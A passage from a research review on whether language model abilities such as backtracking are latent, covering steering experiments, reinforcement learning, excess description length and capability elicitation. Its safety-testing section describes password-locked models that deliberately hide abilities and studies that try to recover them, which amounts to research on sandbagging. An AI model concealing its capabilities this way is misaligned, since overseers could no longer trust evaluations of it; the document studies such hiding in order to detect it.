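The base model therefore has a signal that can trigger backtracking in the reasoning model finetuned from it, but shows no sign of a complete backtracking routine for the signal to switch on. Finetuning seems to have created or strengthened whatever responds to the signal. This is a fairly clear case of borrowing, because the signal existed before the reasoning training. We don't know what the signal does in the base model.

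### Limits of the backtracking result

Ward and colleagues studied one pair of models, and even in that pair v only partly explains backtracking. It is present at many tokens where the model does not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks when v is absent. The researchers suggest that the reasoning model combines several such signals.

Counting keywords is also a rough way to measure backtracking. At the highest steering strength the researchers checked, GPT-4o classified only 48% of the sentences containing a keyword as backtracking. When the researchers read such sentences, they judged about 83% to be real cases, so GPT-4o may have been too strict. The experiment measured how often the model seemed to reconsider, and did not establish that it corrected more mistakes.

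Reasoning models often backtrack without changing their answer. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-weight reasoning models. The models proposed an answer about eight times per solution on average, but in about 87% of solutions they proposed only one distinct answer. Most of this backtracking must therefore have been checking an answer and keeping it.

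A model can also reconsider its answer without writing "Wait" or any other text. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model that passes its activations through the same four layers 30 times before it answers. In 32% of multiple-choice trials, it settled on one option for at least three passes and later switched to another. The new option was correct in 52% of these cases. Llama-3.1-8B has no such loop, so the result may not apply to it.

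### Whether the signal is a lack of confidence

Ward and colleagues tested whether v represents uncertainty, but their results were inconclusive. Cheng and colleagues provide some support for the idea. They had a model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each answer it proposed. They then subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ones to get a direction for confidence.

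Adding the confidence direction just after the model proposed an answer lowered the probability that it would next write a word such as "Wait" by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised that probability by 36 to 42 points. A direction derived from the difference between stopping and backtracking changed the probability about as much, but it had little effect on the model's confidence ratings. Switching from subtracting to adding this second direction moved the ratings by 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 points for the confidence direction.

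This asymmetry would make sense if confidence were one of the inputs to backtracking, while the direction for stopping were closer to the output. But the models' ratings were only weakly correlated with whether they stopped (0.15), so the ratings alone poorly predict when a model will stop. Ward's direction may still represent something else. A researcher could derive the confidence direction in base Llama-3.1-8B, compare it with v, and test whether it makes the reasoning model backtrack.

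### Steering a base model through whole solutions

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim than Ward and colleagues. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, they argue that base models can already perform the individual steps of reasoning, and that later training mainly teaches them when to use each step.

The researchers first clustered reasoning models' activations to sort the sentences in the models' solutions into 10 to 20 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a direction that made a base model more likely to write the sentences a reasoning model had written. They trained one more direction to capture the general style of the solutions.

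The base model then solved problems while a reasoning model read along. When the reasoning model's activations indicated a certain kind of step, the researchers added the corresponding direction to the base model's activations. They tried several strengths and kept the next token that the reasoning model considered most likely. The base model's weights did not change. The results below are for MATH500, a set of competition problems, and the last column is

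(steered base model − base model) / (reasoning model − base model)

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base alone | Base with steering | Reasoning model alone | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 58.6% | 75.4% | 86.4% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% |
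| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

The directions for specific steps account for only part of the 91%. The style direction alone raised the base model's accuracy to 76.8%, almost two thirds of the total improvement. When the researchers chose the category of each step at random, accuracy was 77.8%. Choosing the right step at the right time therefore added 6.6 percentage points, compared with an initial gap of 23 points. Timing matters, but it is hard to conclude from these figures that it is most of what reasoning training teaches.

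The reasoning model may also have supplied more than timing, because the roughly 12% of tokens that Venhoff and colleagues steered could matter much more than the rest. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* compared a small base model with a stronger reasoning model and found that about 8% of tokens accounted for most of the gap between them. These tokens mostly came early in the answer, at points that determined how the model approached the problem. A reasoning model that helps to choose such tokens could contribute much of the solution.

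Steering closed almost none of the gap on these problems for the Llama pair, which Ward and colleagues also studied. It worked much better on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, where it raised accuracy from 37.8% to 63.4%, compared with 83.4% for the reasoning model. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that the directions they found in the smaller models were less precise. Llama-3.1-8B may also have lacked skills that competition problems require and that DeepSeek's finetuning added.

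The type of training may matter too, though results on two tests don't settle whether it does. QwQ-32B learned to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The other three models learned by imitating R1, which can more easily introduce methods that the base model would never try. On MATH500, steering recovered much more of the gap for QwQ-32B than for the imitation-trained model with the same base, although the base model's score differed by four points between the two runs. On GSM8K, steering recovered less of the gap for QwQ-32B (57.9%) than for the other model (81.8%), but the gaps were only 3.8 and 2.2 points, so small differences in accuracy change these percentages a lot.

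The two studies also differ on whether a base model can be steered to backtrack. Venhoff and colleagues report steering base models into each kind of reasoning step, whereas Ward and colleagues never made theirs backtrack. This is probably because they derived their directions differently. Ward's direction comes from what the base model represents before another model backtracks. Venhoff and colleagues trained theirs to produce particular sentences, so their directions could cause backtracking without the connection between signal and behaviour that the base model lacks. Their result shows that the base model can write a backtracking step, but not that it has a dormant mechanism that triggers one.

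### When nothing combines the parts

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a model knew before reinforcement learning. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and a form of modular arithmetic in which made-up symbols replaced the numbers, so the model could not rely on familiar sums. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number.

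A model can work forwards through the operations, which suits the first type of problem, or backwards from the result, which suits the second. The researchers finetuned three versions of the model on solutions to short problems, then used reinforcement learning on longer ones, rewarding only correct final answers. The table shows accuracy on the longer problems.

| Methods in the finetuning solutions | Before reinforcement learning | After |
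|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both, chosen at random | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The version that knew both methods had often failed because it used the wrong one. Within about 40 training steps, it learned to choose the right method for each problem, and it then gradually became better at the methods themselves. The other versions improved only on the type of problem that suited their one method, and never developed the other.

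Reinforcement learning did not teach the model to combine skills either. In another experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues chained problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's accuracy on chains of three to five problems if finetuning had included chains of two. Otherwise, it brought no improvement, although the model could solve the problems separately.

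Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge other researchers' findings that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Both results could be right. Reinforcement learning strengthens attempts that succeed, so it may extend a combination the model already makes sometimes, but not one it never makes. *Composition-RL* (2026) fits this explanation, since training on two-part problems carried over to three-part problems.

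Solved examples in the prompt can sometimes draw out such abilities without training. According to *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), this depends on whether the model identifies the task as a combination of several skills and matches each skill to the right step. Writing out the steps helps because the model can then use one part of the ability at a time, as in graph search.

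### Measuring how much training adds

If a model succeeds after finetuning, the finetuning may have *elicited* an ability the model already had or *taught* it a new one. Accuracy before finetuning can't distinguish these cases, because a model that has an ability but doesn't show it can score as badly as a model that lacks it. A more promising approach is to measure how much the finetuning had to add.

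*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limited how many of a model's parameters could change during finetuning. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement that came from finetuning the whole model. Training a few thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Since models have billions of parameters, such a small change seems unlikely to build a complex ability from scratch.

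The steering directions in Venhoff and colleagues' experiment are comparable in size. Fifteen directions in Llama-3.1-8B would contain about 61,000 numbers. Venhoff and colleagues cite another study by Ward, in which finetuning recovered 73 to 90% of a reasoning model's performance by learning only two vectors for each weight matrix it changed and adding their product to the matrix.

The number of parameters is an indirect measure, since one parameter can hold more or less information. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead estimate how much useful information a model absorbs from its training examples. They measure the model's loss on each example before it trains on that example. The loss is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to the right answer, so it is 2 bits when the model guesses among four options. The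 *excess description length* (EDL) of n examples is

EDL = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n) − n × (final average loss on unseen examples)

Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, a loss of 2 bits, and both end with a loss of 0.1 bits on unseen questions. The first drops to 0.1 bits after five examples, so its EDL is 5 × 1.9 = 9.5 bits, however many more examples follow. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, so its average excess is 0.95 bits and its EDL is about 950 bits. Their accuracy before and after training could be identical, but the first looks like elicitation and the second like teaching.

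A few bits can be enough to elicit an ability because they only have to select among things the model can already do. A single solved example may show that a prompt such as "2 + 2" calls for the sum rather than a description of the problem. *Bits That Count* reports that, in many cases, a few bits from one example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its maximum performance.

The best evidence for EDL comes from an experiment that changed what a model knew beforehand. Teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in one notation made a later task behave like elicitation instead of teaching, and reduced the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. When Donoway and colleagues shuffled the answers, EDL fell almost to zero, as it should when the examples contain nothing general to learn.

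In elicitation, the average information gained per example falls as the training set grows. In teaching, however, it can rise at first, because the model may need to see several components of a skill before it can use any of them well.

Learning the answer format can complicate this pattern, because a model that quickly learns to begin with a digit will improve early even if it still can't count. This partly explains at least one apparent repair to counting. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the loss only on the answer itself.

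EDL also depends on the training procedure, so comparisons are fair only if the procedure stays the same. It was developed for training on correct answers and does not yet cover reinforcement learning. A low value is evidence that the model had most of what it needed. But EDL measures improvement in prediction whatever the mechanism, so it can't show whether the missing piece was a better cue, a way to use the result, or a connection between parts.

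### Consequences for testing abilities

A model that fails in one format may succeed in another. Most of de Varda and colleagues' models added well in digits but poorly in Italian, so testing them only in Italian would suggest that they could barely add. Before concluding that an ability is absent, testers should at least vary the wording, show the model solved examples and let it write out its steps.

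Finetuning is a stronger test. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* introduced models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. Because the researchers hid the ability deliberately, they know it is there and can check which methods reveal it without the password.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used a new method to hide abilities in models, then tried to recover them. Finetuning worked best. Showing the model solved examples or writing the beginning of its answer worked moderately well, but steering its activations was not effective. So when steering fails to produce a behaviour, as it did in Ward and colleagues' base model, the failure is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent. However, abilities that researchers have hidden may be easier or harder to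 recover than those a model fails to use for other reasons.

Failure after finetuning isn't conclusive either. Xu and colleagues' models failed to learn long graph searches when trained directly on them, but some could do them after training on shorter ones. A negative result is therefore most informative when it includes the methods tried, the number of examples, and the kind of training, as in "the model failed after 1,000 examples with written steps".

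Success on a test should also be interpreted cautiously. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, did much worse on month questions about a baby's due date than on the same questions in the standard wording. A test of whether an ability is general should change the notation, the story and the size of the problem separately, since a model may handle one change and not another. After finetuning, the test should also include kinds of problem absent from the training examples, because the model may have learned a method that works only on the kinds it was trained on.

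For safety tests, how hard an ability is to draw out may matter more than whether it is called latent. *Bits That Count* points out that a model that already knows how to do something dangerous poses a different risk from one that lacks the ability, even if neither does it when asked. If a handful of examples is enough to draw out the ability, many people could do it, but fewer could if it takes a large amount of specialised data.

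### Whether every ability is latent

If having the parts is enough, almost any ability can be called latent, and the label doesn't help predict what a model will do. For example, a model that can compare two numbers and copy a token has all the operations it needs to sort a list of any length.

Latency is best defined by what must be added to draw an ability out. An ability is latent relative to a particular method and budget, such as a prompt with three examples or finetuning that supplies at most 100 bits. Latency is then a matter of degree, and a claim that an ability is latent can turn out to be false. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model had the separate skills for linked problems, but reinforcement learning did not lead it to combine them, so the combined ability was not latent relative to that training.

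The addition must also not contain the ability itself. A prompt that states the answer, or a patch that copies it in, doesn't show what the model could do alone. A small change that improves performance on many new problems can't be supplying all of their answers, so the model must be working out much of each solution itself. Venhoff and colleagues argue this way when they point out that 15 directions could not hold the solutions to hundreds of different problems. The argument is weaker in their experiment because the reasoning model also read every problem and helped to choose tokens.

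Even with a fixed budget, some new abilities take little information to teach. A model could learn from one example that an invented word means "add 7", although it could not have known this beforehand. Training would add little information because the model could already add and only the word's meaning would be new. Measuring information therefore can't fully separate eliciting from teaching, and most real cases probably involve some of both. Researchers can still examine which components the model used before and after training, as Ward and colleagues did when they found that the model had learned a new response to a signal it already had.
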